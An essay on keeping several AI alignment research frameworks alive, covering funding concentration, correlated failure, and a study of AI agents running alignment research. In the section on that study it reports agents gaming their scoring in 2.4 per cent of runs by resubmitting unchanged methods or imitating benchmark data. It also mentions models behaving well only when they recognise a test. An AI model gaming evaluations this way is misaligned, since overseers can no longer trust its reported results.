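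Companies can lower that cost by sharing models and tools. Google DeepMind ran its tests on Gemma 2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and had already released a set of autoencoders for it. Training autoencoders is expensive, so this release let outsiders continue the work after DeepMind's team had moved on. It may have done more for plurality than a small grant would have. But results on Gemma may not hold for larger models, and outsiders often cannot check whether they do.

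### A few employers and one large funder

Most of the industry funds iterative alignment, by far the largest agenda in the table. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because the same training that makes a model safer often makes it a better product. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of the five large companies it covers, so researchers there who want to pursue other approaches depend on a small part of the budget.

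Outside the companies, one funder is unusually important. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed as a funder of at least 20 agendas, and it also paid for the review. When Open Philanthropy (2025) invited applications for technical safety research, it described 21 areas, starred its favourites and put a dagger beside those for which it would "have a high bar". It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one.

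Lavoisier's allies had similar influence over careers through the Paris Academy and the *Annales de chimie*. But a dominant funder is more useful to a pluralist than a dominant school, because it can pay for work it thinks will probably fail. Kitcher's self-interested researchers would not have moved to a programme that needed six people, whereas a funder could hire six. The danger is that all its grants depend on the same few people's judgement. Several funders with separate advisers would protect against this better than one funder with a long list of grants.

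### Frameworks that fail together

Keeping rivals protects a field only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three frameworks each have a 40 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose the frameworks share an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and all three fail if it is. If the assumption is true, each has an independent 25 per cent chance of failing. Each framework's overall chance of failing is still 40 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but the chance that all three fail rises to about 21 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³). Adding more frameworks that share the assumption cannot bring that chance below 20 per cent.

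Rival frameworks can share a mistake, as they did in chemistry. Stahl and Lavoisier each explained fire by a special substance that nobody could isolate, so keeping both systems would not have protected chemists from that mistake.

A funder that wants a hedge should therefore compare the assumptions behind research agendas before counting how many agendas it funds. Unlike inoculation prompting and steering, which make a poor pair, iterative alignment and control make a good one, because iterative alignment depends on models being fairly easy to align and control is meant to work if they aren't.

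Alignment frameworks also have the advantage that they can be used together, unlike rival theories of combustion. A chemist had to choose whether a calx contained oxygen or lacked phlogiston, but a company can train a model by iterative methods, monitor its reasoning and restrict what it can do, all at once. Each safeguard may catch something the others miss, so variety is valuable even after one framework has proved the best, provided that the safeguards do not all have the same weakness.

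### Research at four dollars an hour

Research on some problems is now cheaper, which makes it easier to keep several frameworks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to run research on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Two of the three are on Anthropic's staff or in its fellowship programme.

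For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After another AI system had approved the code, the agent spent about half an hour training a small model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

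(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that reached 80 per cent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero, which discouraged the agents from fixing only the easy part.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

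Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' best method probably owed something to luck because it was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts. The authors accept that this was not a direct comparison.

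Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours of work.

In Kitcher's model, the case for pursuing rival frameworks gets stronger when research takes fewer resources. When a field can make many more attempts, each extra attempt at the favourite programme adds less, and unlikely ideas become worth trying. AI agents could also do the routine work of a framework that has only three people working on it.

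But only some research has become cheaper. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these faults with problems whose answers people cannot easily check, such as finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers. If a research hour costs $4 where there is a benchmark and $150 where there isn't, funders will be tempted to pay mostly for work that has benchmarks. Allchin describes a similar change in the Chemical Revolution, when chemists turned to questions they could answer with a balance and neglected energy.

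Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into families and found that diversity stayed flat or declined slightly while scores rose. How widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did. This is only weak evidence against pluralism, because all the methods fell within one framework, that of retraining a model to do better on benchmarks.

The set-up also discouraged variety. All five agents ran on the same model, read the same survey and saw every result on a common leaderboard. Zollman's simulations suggest that such a group is the most likely to drop a good idea after a misleading result. Researchers could easily run the agents in separate groups, or on models from different companies, and see whether they found anything new.

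A laboratory could also assign each group a direction. Chen and colleagues did this in 30 runs that each began from one person's idea, and found that it did not improve the results. If it does not make them much worse either, a laboratory could still assign different directions as a hedge.

Scoring also encourages cheating. In 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 monitored runs, agents broke the rules, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, or by building training data that imitated the benchmark. These runs were excluded. Where there is no benchmark, a person would have to read the work to catch such tricks, which would reduce the saving.

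### Concentrate or spread?

Few researchers want the whole field to adopt one framework. The more serious proposal is to put most of the effort into today's language models and drop methods that do not soon help with them. Smith and colleagues come close to this when they say that if autoencoders will eventually be useful for ambitious tasks, "they should enable us to do something new today". Without such a test, a group can spend years improving its method by standards that only it cares about.

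There is also some evidence that present methods work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that this improvement is not keeping up with the rising stakes. If that is right, putting more people on methods that already help may be the quickest way to reduce the danger, especially since the systems that matter may arrive within a few years and resemble current ones.

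This is a strong argument for where *most* people should work. It is weaker for the remaining few, because it relies on future systems resembling present ones, and a hedge is meant to cover the case where they don't. Progress on current measures would not reveal that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Demanding immediate results would also have ruled out early work on some methods that later proved useful. Clausius's suggestion that particles in water split by chance likewise had no practical use when he made it in 1857.

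Those who favour spreading the effort can add that the field has not settled much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus". Researchers do agree on some priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluating systems, specifying their purpose and verifying that they meet it, but researchers could pursue each within several frameworks.

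Alignment research would gain very little by closing its small rival frameworks. By Arb Research's highest staff estimates, the learning-theoretic agenda, brain-like safety, natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) and heuristic explanations (a mathematical way to predict a network's behaviour) have 28 people in total. Moving all 28 to iterative alignment would enlarge it by less than 6 per cent, and many of them are mathematicians or theorists who would have to retrain.

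Doubling them would also be cheap if suitable people exist, but Refine's five participants produced no radically new agenda in three months. It would probably be easier to give existing small groups enough money to train successors. The learning-theoretic agenda has three researchers, so it could end because two of them took other jobs, even if nobody had found a fault in it.
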